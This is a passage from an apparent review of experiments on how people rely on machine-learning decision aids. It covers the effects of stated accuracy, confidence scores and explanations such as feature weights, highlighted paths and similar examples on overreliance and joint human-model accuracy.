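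Without a label, these clues helped only slightly, and only the two kinds of highlighting brought a significant gain. Lai and Tan concede that the highlighting might not have helped without the three practice reviews, after which participants saw the correct answer. One participant wrote that the deceptive practice review had the most "My's" and "I's", and that they had looked for the same pattern afterwards.

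| What participants saw with the review | Correct judgments |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Label and the statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The label alone added about 11 points, and the heatmap added almost as much again as the accuracy statement did. But the heatmap may have helped people pick out the right labels, or it may just have made them follow all labels more often. Lai and Tan report that people who saw the label and the heatmap followed 78.7% of the labels. Since the model was right on 87% of the reviews, we can work out how often they followed right labels (r) and wrong labels (w):

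share of labels followed = 0.87r + 0.13w = 78.7%

correct judgments = 0.87r + 0.13(1 − w) = 72.5%

Solving the two equations shows that people with the heatmap followed about 79% of the model's right labels and 74% of its wrong ones, a difference of only about five points.

Lai and Tan found that people followed right labels more often than wrong ones in all five versions for which they made this comparison, but the difference was significant in only two. They concluded that people can to some extent tell when the model is right. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy interpreted the same results less favourably in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020). They pointed out that every feature Lai and Tan added made people follow the model more often whether it was right or wrong, which was enough to raise accuracy in this task. The heatmap calculation supports their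 interpretation.

In one of the nine versions, Lai and Tan highlighted randomly chosen words next to the label. People followed 73.4% of the labels, significantly more than when they saw the label alone, so some of the effect came from having extra detail on the screen. With the real heatmap, they followed 78.7%, so the weights also influenced them.

Lai and Tan also tested false accuracy figures, which they do not recommend for real use. They told some participants that the model was right about 70%, 60% or 50% of the time, without changing its labels. People followed the model a little less as the figure fell, but those who read "50%" still followed it significantly more often than those who saw no figure, although a model that is right half the time on a two-way question is no better than a coin toss. When the researchers added that 50% "means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times", people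 followed the model about 10% less often, and their accuracy fell by about 7%, to roughly the level of people who saw no figure. People apparently understood the frequency better than the percentage, which made them less accurate because the figure was false.

### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Lai and Tan's participants learned the correct answers only during practice, so they had little to check the accuracy figure against. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, gave people both an accuracy figure and some experience of the model. Their 1,994 crowd workers predicted the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, a participant read a profile of one dater, including what the dater valued in a partner and how they had rated the other person, and predicted whether the dater wanted to meet that person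 again. The participant then saw the model's yes-or-no prediction and could revise the answer. The daters' own recorded answers were the ground truth.

Some participants read that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier cases, and others read no figure. The figures were true because the researchers had built a separate model for each one, but all the models made the same predictions on the 40 dates in the experiment. Apart from chance, any difference in how often people followed the predictions must therefore have come from the stated figure. Halfway through, participants saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% in every group.

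Before this feedback, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than those who had read 60%, 70% or nothing. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation between participants in the switch fraction. After the feedback, its effect was still significant but explained only 1.4%. Half the participants could earn ten cents for each correct final prediction, up to $4 on top of a flat $1.50, but this bonus had no detectable effect on how often they followed the model. Yin and colleagues warn that much higher stakes might have an effect, such as when a doctor makes a life-or-death decision.

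People in all ten groups followed the model more often after the feedback, even those who had read that it was 95% accurate and then learned that it had scored only 80%. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had been at least as accurate as the model in the first half, so nearly everyone had just learned that it was better than they were. Yin and colleagues think that people compare the model's observed accuracy with their own. In support, they looked at participants who had scored above the model's stated accuracy but below 80%, such as someone who read 60% and scored 70%. These people generally followed the model more after the feedback, although the stated figure implied that they were more accurate than it was. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers made the comparison after the fact and two of the four groups they examined had only 14 and 16 people.

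In a further experiment with 757 people, Yin and colleagues varied how accurate the model was in the first half. If it had been right on all 20 dates, people who had read that its accuracy was 90% still followed it more than those who had read 60%. If it had been right on only 55%, the stated accuracy no longer made a detectable difference. A last experiment, with 1,042 people, again varied the model's accuracy in the first half but showed everyone the same predictions in the second. People followed the model more often if it had done better in the first half, whether they had read that its accuracy was 50% or 90%. This time the stated accuracy made a difference even when people had seen the model get only 55% right. The researchers suspect this is because 50% and 90% are further apart than 60% and 90%.

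A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer of 20 cases right about 13% of the time, so an observed accuracy of 80% is weak evidence against a stated accuracy of 90% based on many more cases. The same model will get 11 or fewer right in less than one in 10,000 sets of 20. People who largely kept relying on the stated figure after seeing 80% accuracy, and stopped after seeing 55%, were therefore behaving sensibly, although the experiments didn't measure what they believed. Yin and colleagues recommend that designers explain the uncertainty in an accuracy figure based on a few cases, so that people don't abandon a good model after a bad start.

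Because the researchers assigned the accuracy figures at random, they could show that a figure caused people to follow the model more often, but only for one task, among crowd workers, in one short session. Professionals know far more about their cases than crowd workers know about speed dating, and they may use the same aid for years. Yin and colleagues ask how long people would take to notice that a model does worse in use than its developers stated, but a session of 40 predictions is too short to test this.

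### Judging a model by whether it agrees

In many jobs, people don't learn quickly whether a model's prediction was right. A lender waits years to see whether a borrower repays, and a college never finds out how an applicant it rejected would have done. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, suspected that people without this feedback judge a model by how often it agrees with them, at least on cases where they feel sure.

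They tested this with the speed-dating task. In a pilot, 315 people made predictions and rated their confidence, and the researchers picked 20 dates on which at least 80% of people gave the same answer and felt confident about it. The majority was right on 14 of these dates and wrong on six. In the experiment, 301 new participants judged all 20 with a model that gave the majority's answer on 100%, 70% or 40% of them, but was right on 14 in every version. In the 40% version, the model disagreed with the majority on the six dates the majority got wrong and on six it got right, which kept the model's total at 14. Participants received no feedback on accuracy. They then judged ten harder dates, on which everyone saw the same predictions, seven of them right.

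People whose model had agreed with them more in the first 20 cases followed it more often on the last ten, and the difference between 100% and 40% agreement was significant. They followed it more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. They also rated it as more accurate, competent and reliable.

Lu and Yin note that judging a model by agreement works well if people are usually right when they feel sure. It fails when people and the model make the same errors, because the model then looks better than it is. A model that always gives the majority's answer cannot correct a typical participant. The model with 40% agreement was right on all six dates that most people confidently got wrong, but people relied on it least.

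In their next experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 people how accurate the model had been on the first 20 dates, which was either 50% or 80%. People followed the more accurate model more often, and earlier agreement no longer had a detectable effect overall. Where someone can calculate the model's accuracy, telling people that figure is probably an easy way to reduce the influence of earlier agreement.

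The last of the three experiments, with 402 people and again no feedback, varied whether people felt sure of their own answers on the dates where the model agreed or disagreed with them. Among people who had mostly agreed with the model on dates they felt sure about, those it contradicted on other such dates relied on it less afterward than those it contradicted on dates they were unsure of. Among people who had mostly agreed with it on dates they felt unsure about, it made no detectable difference which kind of answer it contradicted. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel unsure of their own judgment may therefore ignore a useful warning sign. This result is less secure than the other two, because the groups turned out to differ in how often they agreed with the model, and the researchers had to drop nearly a quarter of the participants to make them comparable.

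### Confidence in a single prediction

Unlike an accuracy figure, a confidence score changes from case to case, so it might show people which predictions to doubt. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the income task, on which people could be nearly as accurate as the model. Crowd workers saw profiles that each listed eight attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status. Next to each attribute, the screen showed how many people in ten with that value earned more than $50,000 a year, the task's threshold. Participants practised on 20 profiles with feedback and then judged 40 more. In each case they answered first, saw whatever the screen showed about the model, chose between their own answer and the model's, and then learned the correct answer. They earned five cents for each correct final answer and lost two cents for each wrong one.

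Zhang and colleagues assigned 72 participants to eight versions, nine to each. The versions differed in whether participants saw the model's confidence, whether they saw its prediction, and whether the model had access to marital status, the most informative attribute. Participants who couldn't see the prediction had to decide whether to let the model handle a case without knowing its answer. Confidence was shown as a frequency, for example that the model is correct eight times out of ten on similar people. The researchers drew eight cases from each ten-point band of confidence between 50% and 100%. This gave participants many more low-confidence cases than random sampling would have, and it lowered the model's accuracy to 75%, compared with 65% for participants working alone.

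Showing the model's confidence score helped participants calibrate their trust in the model. Participants who didn't see the score chose the model's answer about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw it chose the model's answer much more often when confidence was above 80%, and apparently less often when it was below 60%. The same pattern appeared when participants delegated cases to the model without seeing its prediction.

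But showing the model's confidence did not make the final decisions significantly more accurate. Zhang and colleagues explain that the cases that were hard for the model overlapped with those that were hard for people. When the model was confident, participants had usually reached the same answer already, so switching to its answer could rarely help. When it was not confident, their own answers were no more accurate. In the lowest confidence band, 50% to 60%, the model should be right about 55% of the time, so overruling it improves accuracy only for someone who is right more often than that on the same cases. The participants were less accurate than the model in every band, although the gap was smaller in the low ones.

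A confidence score therefore tells people when the model is likely to be wrong, but this helps only if they are right in some of those cases. Zhang and colleagues call the cases that a person or model tends to get wrong its error boundary, and they argue that confidence scores should help more when the two boundaries differ. They tried to create such a difference by withholding marital status from one model and telling participants that they knew more than it did. This had no clear effect, probably because the model without marital status was almost as accurate as the full one (83% compared with 84%). The error boundary explanation fits the data, but they didn't test it with people who had real knowledge of their own.

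A confidence score also has to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the predictions given 80% confidence should be correct. Zhang and colleagues checked that their model's scores were, but they note that some kinds of model do not meet this standard without a correction. One is the support vector machine, which Lai and Tan used to classify the hotel reviews. Poor calibration is not visible when users see only the predicted label, but a badly calibrated score shown next to it would give them a wrong idea of how likely the label is to be correct.

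In a second experiment, nine new participants saw an explanation instead of the confidence score. It was a bar chart of how far each attribute had pushed the prediction towards higher or lower income, calculated with the Shapley method, a standard way of dividing a prediction among its inputs. Participants did not use the chart to judge the model's confidence, although bars of nearly equal length in both directions mean that the evidence almost cancels out. They chose the model's answer about as often at every level of confidence, as did those who saw only the prediction, and their final accuracy was no better and perhaps slightly worse.

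Zhang and colleagues suspect that people without training in machine learning check whether the main reason sounds sensible rather than adding up the bars in the chart. Being married was a sensible main reason for a high income, and it topped the chart in both doubtful and clear cases. The comparison had 27 participants, nine with each kind of screen, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

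In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) examined how people respond when they see both a model's overall accuracy and its confidence score. The model's confidence affected how accurate people believed it was, but its stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence on whether they followed it. If this holds elsewhere, designers who add an overall accuracy figure could weaken the influence of the confidence score, which is the only one of the two that varies by case.

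### The same score for different defendants

All these experiments averaged their results over the people being predicted, so they could not show whether a user treats the same score differently for different people. This matters a great deal when the score helps decide who goes to jail. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, studied this with their pretrial task, in which participants estimate how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. Some participants saw only the defendant's profile, and others also saw the prediction of a model, called a risk assessment. Participants earned more for accurate predictions.

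Seeing the score led participants to raise their risk predictions for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. Green and Chen call this a disparate interaction. In a hypothetical case, a participant first puts two defendants at 40%, and the model then scores both at 50%. If the participant moves to 50% for the Black defendant but only to 43% for the white one, the final predictions differ even though the model's scores are equal. Testing the model alone or measuring overall accuracy would not detect this.

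In *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS talk about her work with Green on pretrial release and lending, Chen reported that people who saw risk assessments also became more averse to risk. Seeing a score can therefore change how cautious people are as well as their estimate of the risk, and a more accurate score would not necessarily prevent that.

Green and Chen's comparison shows that the score changed crowd workers' predictions. Judges have more experience, know more about the case, and answer publicly for the result. They may resist the score more than crowd workers do, or use it just as unevenly. Green and Chen regard their experiment as a first step and call for rigorous studies of how judges interpret and use these scores.

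## Online experiments on adding explanations

A low confidence score signals that a prediction may be wrong but doesn't help people judge it. Many researchers hoped that explanations would, because people who could see a model's reasons would notice bad ones and overrule the model. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, mention a medical model that encouraged this hope. It had learned to associate a history of asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, and medical experts who could see how it weighed each factor suspected a false pattern in the data.

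Those experts were examining a whole model. Someone using a decision aid only needs to know whether the model is right about the case on the screen, and a list of reasons may not be enough to judge that. In Zhang and colleagues' income experiment, a bar chart of reasons did not help people choose when to follow the model, but only nine people saw the chart. Other researchers tested explanations on hundreds of people.

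### What participants saw

In most of these experiments, participants saw which information had counted most towards a prediction. The screen highlighted the most influential words in a text, as in Lai and Tan's heatmap, or showed a chart with a weight for each attribute in a profile. Researchers often calculated the weights with LIME, a method that fits a simple formula to a complex model's behaviour around one case. These weights describe the model, not the case, so if the word "spotless" pushed a hotel review towards "genuine", a highlight on that word is accurate even when a paid writer invented the review.

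Other participants saw similar cases from the training data, usually with their true outcomes, or an if-then rule that was enough to produce the prediction. A counterfactual is a change that would reverse the prediction. For example, the model would have put someone above the income threshold if they had worked 50 hours a week instead of 40. A written rationale is a sentence or two arguing for the answer.

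Researchers tested these forms of explanation unevenly. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) lists the results of 29 decision tasks in which people saw explanations. Participants saw highlighted words or feature weights in 18 tasks, rationales in seven, and counterfactuals in none. Claims that explanations failed in this period therefore mostly refer to feature weights.

### Teams that did worse than the model

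Bansal and colleagues looked back at earlier studies that had reported a benefit from explanations. In each one, people with the model's help were more accurate than people alone, but the model would have done better still without them. The table gives their figures. Its last column, calculated from the others, is the share of the distance between the person's score and the model's that people covered with help:

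share of the gap closed = (person with model − person alone) / (model alone − person alone)

| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake hotel reviews (Lai and Tan) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | 65% |
| Fake hotel reviews (another study) | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% | 61% |
| Income | 65% | 75% | 73% | 80% |
| Loan default (scaled score) | 0 | 1 | 0.682 | 68% |
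| Risk of low blood oxygen (AUC) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 80% |
| Fat content of food | 46% | 75% | 74% | 97% |
| House prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 | 76% |

AUC is the probability that a patient who develops the problem gets a higher risk score than one who does not. In the studies of loan default, low blood oxygen and house prices, participants gave a number instead of choosing a label. They could therefore move part of the way towards the model's estimate, as in the judge-advisor experiments, which makes the terms overreliance and underreliance harder to apply. The house price study, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, is the furthest from classification, because its outcome was an amount and not a yes or no. Bansal and colleagues also mention a study of quiz questions, but they had no exact score for the model on the questions used.

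The first row comes from people who saw the model's accuracy but no highlighted words, so it isn't really a result about explanations. People who saw the heatmap did slightly worse, so the correction doesn't affect Bansal and colleagues' argument. But it shows how easy it is to confuse the effects of an explanation with those of other details on the screen.

Bansal and colleagues point out that when a model is much more accurate than its users, the users may make nearly all of its mistakes and many others of their own. Even a perfect explanation would then have little room to help. To give explanations a fairer chance, they designed an experiment in which the model was about as accurate as the participants.

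### A model as accurate as its users

Bansal and colleagues report results from 1,626 crowd workers, with about 100 in each version of each task. Some judged whether each of 50 beer reviews was mostly positive or negative, and others judged 50 book reviews. The rest answered 20 four-choice questions from a preparation book for the American law school admission test. In pilot studies, unaided people had scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the law questions. The researchers chose the cases so that the model scored 84% on both sets of reviews, and it scored 65% on the law questions.

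The advice was on the screen from the start, and participants learned the correct answer after every case. For the reviews, they earned five cents per correct answer. They could also earn a bonus of 50 cents for scoring above 90% or a dollar for scoring above 95%, but not by accepting every label.

One group worked alone, another saw the model's answer and confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the simplest explanation highlighted the words that had counted most towards the predicted label. A fuller version also highlighted, in a different colour, the words that counted against that label. An adaptive version highlighted both kinds of words only when the model's confidence was below its median, on the theory that people most need counterarguments when the model is unsure. Some people saw phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand, as a test of whether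 better explanations would help.

No automatic method could produce sensible explanations for the law questions, so a researcher shortened the book's explanation of each correct answer to at most two sentences. The book gave no arguments for the wrong answers, so the researcher wrote some in the same tone. When the model was wrong, participants read a short, competent argument for the wrong answer.

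On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. When shown the model's label and confidence score, people reached 89%, so the pair achieved complementary performance. People who also saw highlighted words for the predicted label reached 88%, which was not significantly different (p = 0.24). On all three tasks, every group that received advice was more accurate than both people alone and the model alone. But no kind of explanation, including those the researchers wrote, significantly improved on the confidence score.

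Two effects nearly cancelled out in the averages. People who saw reasons for the model's answer as well as its confidence score were more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was correct. Compared with people who saw only the score, they did better when the model was right, but worse on beer reviews and law questions when it was wrong.

On book reviews, by contrast, people who saw highlights for the predicted label did 5% better than the confidence group when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because people could easily see most of the model's mistakes on book reviews. Participants learned the right answer each time, so they may have become wary of the model early on. One participant stopped taking its advice after two wrong answers. In a sample of written comments, 30% of book review participants said they had mostly ignored the model, compared with 23%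 for beer reviews and 11% for the law questions. The researchers proposed this reason after seeing the results, and the tasks differed in other ways too.

In the same comments, 42% of those who had seen an explanation mentioned using it, but only 5% said they had used it to check the model's reasoning. Another 9% said they had used the highlights to read faster. Highlighting a positive first sentence can lead a reader to miss a negative last one, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that this happened less when the screen also highlighted evidence for the opposite answer.

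The confidence score was also hard to improve on in this experiment. The model misclassified eight of the 50 reviews in each set, and seven of those errors were in the half with lower confidence. A participant who rechecked only the reviews with confidence below about 89% would have looked again at nearly every error. Some participants worked out such a rule, and they mostly reported thresholds between 80% and 100%.

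The adaptive explanations made people agree with the model less often when it was unsure, but their final accuracy did not rise significantly. One likely reason is that the model was still right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews, so a person who became more sceptical of all 25 would have rejected more right labels than wrong ones. People needed a way to find the seven errors, and neither the highlighted words nor the counterarguments gave them one.

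Consistent with this, Guo and colleagues later analyzed the law school data and attributed most of the lost points to people following the model on the wrong questions. People still preferred some of the explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked adaptive explanations called the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group was no more accurate.

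### Rules, toxic comments and forests

Everyone in Bansal and colleagues' explanation groups also saw a confidence score, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations improve on a prediction alone. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) made that comparison with 300 crowd workers in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* Half judged whether people earned more than $88,000 (the usual $50,000 threshold, adjusted for inflation), and half judged whether defendants would reoffend. In each half, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with a rule. The rule named a few attributes that were enough to determine the prediction, whatever the values of the others. Everyone judged 50 cases and was told the right answer after each.

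The model predicted incomes correctly about 84% of the time. People who saw its prediction were more accurate than people working alone, and adding the rule brought no significant further gain (p = 0.28). On reoffending, the model was right about 69% of the time and people working alone were right 63.7% of the time. Neither the prediction nor the rule made a significant difference there. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the group that saw only the prediction, they could have concluded that explanations help, because people who saw the rule were clearly more accurate on incomes than people working alone.

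Unlike Bansal and colleagues, they found no sign that explanations made people follow the model more. Participants accepted correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but did so about as much with the rule as without it. The rule didn't noticeably slow them down either, so many may have barely read it. Only 14 of the 200 people who had the model's help were more accurate than the model. Ten of them saw only the prediction about reoffending, and the other four also saw a rule. These numbers are too small to show that rules did harm, but they are no evidence that rules helped people catch errors.

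Fok and Weld list similar failures in other studies. Carton and colleagues (2020) gave people highlighted words to help them detect toxic comments, but the highlights did not produce complementary performance. Wang and Yin (2021) gave people feature weights for a familiar task, predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and a less familiar one, predicting what kind of forest covers a piece of land. The weights did not produce complementary performance in either task.

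Two groups argued that the experiments had tested explanations that were very unlikely to work. They were responding to the view, which seemed plausible by 2021, that people accept explained advice without thinking, whatever the explanation.

### Making answers cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice. A person can do the task alone, check the system's answer or accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort but means accepting the errors too. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, it doesn't make checking the answer more attractive. An explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier, or if a right answer is worth more.

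They tested this with mazes, because they could make a maze harder without changing anything else. Each maze had one start and four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In pilot studies, people working alone had been right 83.5% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw a highlighted path leading to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. Participants got feedback during practice but not during the main part, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

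In the first study, 340 people worked on mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Without a path, they accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones, as the theory implied. The path clearly reduced overreliance only in the hardest mazes, where people were also more accurate with it than with the suggestion alone.

Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret this as support for their theory, including the prediction that explanations make no difference on easy tasks. Their data support that prediction less strongly. For the hardest mazes, the estimated reduction in overreliance was 1.74 on the scale of their statistical model. For the easy mazes it was 0.16, but the credible interval, the range in which the true value probably lies, ran from −1.68 to 2.17. That range includes effects as large as the one estimated for the hardest mazes. For medium mazes, the estimate was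 0.92 and most of the interval was above zero. The results show that paths help in hard mazes, but how much they help in easier ones remains uncertain.

The second study added 170 people who received the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". The directions contained the same information as the highlighted path but took more effort to follow. People who saw them accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw highlights, and about as many as people who saw no explanation.

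A small third study tested two ways to make errors obvious. For 16 people the path stopped where it hit a wall, and for another 15 it turned blue from that point on. In the hardest mazes, nobody in the blue group accepted any of their three wrong suggestions, 45 in total. This would be hard to build into a real product, because a system that can detect where its path breaks the rules could discard the path and look for another one.

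The first three studies share many participants because the second and third reused groups from earlier ones. The fourth is more independent. It recruited 114 new people, gave them all hard mazes, and paid them one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They overrelied less when a correct answer was worth 50 cents. The highlighted path again reduced overreliance, which confirms the main result of the first study.

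In the fifth study, 76 people chose between solving a maze with only the suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers raised or lowered the smaller payment after each choice to find how much people would give up for the explanation. People gave up 18.6 more credits, or a little under two cents, for highlighted paths than for written directions. They also gave up more for an explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones.

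The five studies, with 731 people in total, show that overreliance depends on effort and reward, but they tested this only in a game, with explanations that the researchers had designed to expose every error. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI, an institute where some of her co-authors worked, that developers have few techniques that make checking much easier than doing the task. "Maybe we need to build some," she said (*AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, 2023).

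### Explanations that let people verify

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people outperform both the model and their own unaided judgment only to the extent that it lets them check whether the model's answer is correct. In their view, how faithfully the explanation describes the model's reasoning hardly matters.

They compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, which seem to take enormous effort to solve but whose solutions are quick to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Trying every colouring of a large network takes far too long, but checking a finished one only requires looking at each connection once. Similarly, finding the way out of a maze may mean exploring every dead end, but checking a proposed route only means following it.

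A simple calculation shows why this could make even a weak model useful. Suppose a person can spot every wrong answer at a glance, accepts the rest, and solves the wrong ones alone:

accuracy of the pair = a + (1 − a) × h

Here a is the model's accuracy and h is the person's accuracy on the cases the model gets wrong. If the model is right 60% of the time and the person would be right on 70% of its errors, the pair scores 0.60 + (0.40 × 0.70) = 88%. Without a way to check the model's answers, the person can follow the model and score 60%, ignore it and score what they would have scored alone, or guess when to follow it.

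Feature weights rarely let people check whether an answer is correct. Fok and Weld write that weights tend to strengthen a person's confidence when they match the person's own ideas, even though the answer may still be wrong. When the weights don't match, people often find it easier to explain the difference away. People can verify the answer to a factual question when the system quotes the sentence containing it from a trusted source. Highlighted words in a beer review look much the same on screen, but people can't tell from them whether the whole review is positive.

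In their table of 29 results, only five tasks had explanations that allowed verification, and all five showed complementary performance, meaning that people using the model did better than either people or the model alone. None of the other 24 showed a gain that they could credit to the explanation. Three of those 24, including two of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, did show complementary performance, but confidence scores without explanations were enough to produce it.

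This neat split deserves some suspicion because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when they already knew how the studies had turned out. They count a study of quiz questions among their five successes, but Bansal and colleagues, who included both Fok and Weld, had listed it among the studies that showed no complementary performance. Another of the five is the maze task, for which Vasconcelos and colleagues compared highlighted paths with bare suggestions. In their first study, no group worked through the main mazes without the system. They showed that explanations improved on the suggestion alone in hard mazes, which is weaker than showing complementary performance. The other three successes were all question-answering tasks.

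### Following one's own intuition

To study what people think when they look at an explanation, Valerie Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they judged either a person's income or the profession of someone described in a short biography. The participants were mostly engineers, researchers and doctoral students, and 73% had graduate degrees. Each first judged 16 cases alone, then the same 16 in a different order with the model's prediction. The researchers picked the cases so that the model was right on 10 of the 16 (62.5%).

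For eight of the cases, participants saw feature weights, shown as a bar chart or as highlighted words. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases in the training data, each with the model's prediction and the true answer. If they had just copied the true answers of these similar cases, they would have scored about 60%.

The first answers make it possible to calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) from Chen and colleagues' breakdown of the results, but each figure is based on only 14 to 24 decisions.

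| | Incomes: weights | Incomes: examples | Biographies: highlights | Biographies: examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAIR | 70.6% | 66.7% | 72.2% | 58.3% |
| RSR | 42.9% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy | 60.6% | 71.1% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

People working alone had scored 61.1% on incomes and 60.0% on biographies. Feature weights and highlights made no significant difference to accuracy. They helped people when the model was right and misled them when it was wrong, as Bansal and colleagues had found with beer reviews. With examples, people beat both their own earlier score and the model's 62.5% on both tasks. The gain over working alone was significant for biographies (p = 0.04) but not for incomes (p = 0.07). Chen and colleagues ask readers to look at the trends rather than the p-values.

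They used the recordings to identify three ways people came to overrule the model. Some had a strong view of the answer. One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods earn well, and ignored a prediction that contradicted this. Others found fault with the model's reasons, such as the weight it gave to age. Still others noticed signs that the model was unreliable in the kind of case they were judging.

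Examples were especially good at showing people that the model might be wrong. Chen and colleagues' figures include 23 cases in which the model had been wrong about both neighbours. It was wrong about the new case every time, and participants gave the right answer in 20 of them. In another 33 cases, the model was wrong although it had been right about both neighbours, and participants gave the right answer in only nine. The examples were therefore useful mainly when they showed the model making mistakes on similar cases.

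Feature weights were a weaker sign. Few people mentioned it when the weights on both sides were similar in size, a clue that Zhang and colleagues' participants had also overlooked. The weights also seemed to interfere with people's own judgment. One participant complained that highlighted words made them "think less". In ten cases, people gave up a correct answer about a biography after seeing the highlights, and in four of those they followed the model despite disagreeing with the explanation.

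The participants were reading the explanations closely while being recorded, so it is hard to attribute their mistakes to laziness, the usual explanation for overreliance among crowd workers. But Buçinca and colleagues had earlier suspected that thinking aloud changes how people use explanations, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have been more engaged than ordinary users.

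The study had no group that saw only the model's prediction, with or without a confidence score. Seeing two wrong neighbours gives a person much the same information as a low confidence score, so the examples might have helped no more than a score would have. Seeing each case a second time can't explain the gain on its own, because participants also saw the cases a second time with feature weights and didn't improve significantly.

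Chen and colleagues use the warning signs to explain why their results conflict with those of Wang and Yin, who found that examples improved appropriate reliance less than feature weights did. Wang and Yin showed only examples that their model got right, so participants could not see it fail on a similar case. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also differed in their tasks and participants.

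### Do these accounts explain the null results?

The table shows what a person would have had to do to check an answer in several of the experiments, and how explanations changed people's acceptance of wrong answers. It compares explanations with a confidence score in Bansal and colleagues' tasks and with a prediction alone in the others.

| Task | Way to check the answer | Acceptance of wrong answers with explanations |
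| --- | --- | --- |
| Beer reviews | Read the review (about 17 seconds) | Higher |
| Book reviews | Read the review (about 17 seconds) | Lower |
| Law school questions | Work out the answer (about a minute) | Higher |
| Incomes and reoffending, with rules | None on the screen | No detectable change |
| Easy and medium mazes | Solve the maze or follow the path | No detectable change |
| Hardest mazes | Follow the highlighted path | Lower |

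The verification argument fits the forecasts of income and reoffending well. A rule about someone's age and previous arrests can't show whether police arrested that person again, so neither more effort nor a better-designed chart would help a participant check the forecast. The results on bonuses also fit the argument. A larger bonus reduced overreliance in the mazes, where effort could reveal an error. The bonus in Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiment had no such effect, and nothing in a dating profile could have told people for certain whether the model was right. This comparison is rough because the bonuses differed in size.

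Effort accounts well for why explanations failed to help with reviews and law questions. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the reviews were too easy for an explanation to save any work, and that the law school arguments were too complicated. But effort does not account for why people accepted more wrong answers when they saw explanations on beer reviews and law questions. If explanations simply saved no work, people should have ignored them and accepted wrong answers as often as before. The written maze directions were also tedious to check, and they did not increase overreliance compared with the suggestion alone.

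One difference is that the law school arguments made a case for an answer, whereas a list of turns doesn't. Highlights in a review may do harm in another way, by making it easier to skip the rest of the text. An explanation can make an answer easier to accept as well as easier to check, and the designer may not know which it will do until people use it. None of these studies varied persuasiveness and ease of checking separately, so this account of the harm is a conjecture.

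The book review results don't fit either argument neatly. Book reviews take as long to read as beer reviews, and the highlights are just as little help in verifying an answer, but the effects on wrong answers were opposite. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to distrust a model whose errors they could see. That depends on the feedback after each case, and has more to do with people's experience of the model than with the explanations.

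Chen and colleagues' examples are a harder test of Fok and Weld's claim that explanations must allow verification, because people seem to have achieved complementary performance with explanations that verify nothing. The fact that two similar people have high incomes doesn't prove that a third does. If the result holds up in a larger experiment, with a confidence score for comparison, the claim is too strong, and a reliable sign that the model is likely to be wrong would sometimes be enough. Fok and Weld leave some room for this, since they describe verification as a matter of degree.

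Their argument remains discouraging for many of the decisions that aids were meant to support. A judge can't verify whether a defendant will be arrested next year, and a lender can't verify whether an applicant will repay. Some medical decisions are more promising, since software that marks a spot on an X-ray shows a doctor where to look, and the doctor may recognise what is there.

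## Online experiments on when and how the advice is shown

An explanation lets people check an answer only if they read it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues argue that people mostly don't read them. They suggest that people form a general impression of a system's competence and then follow its recommendations by habit, without weighing each one. The mere presence of an explanation can strengthen that impression, so people may follow wrong advice more often, even when the explanation would have exposed the error.

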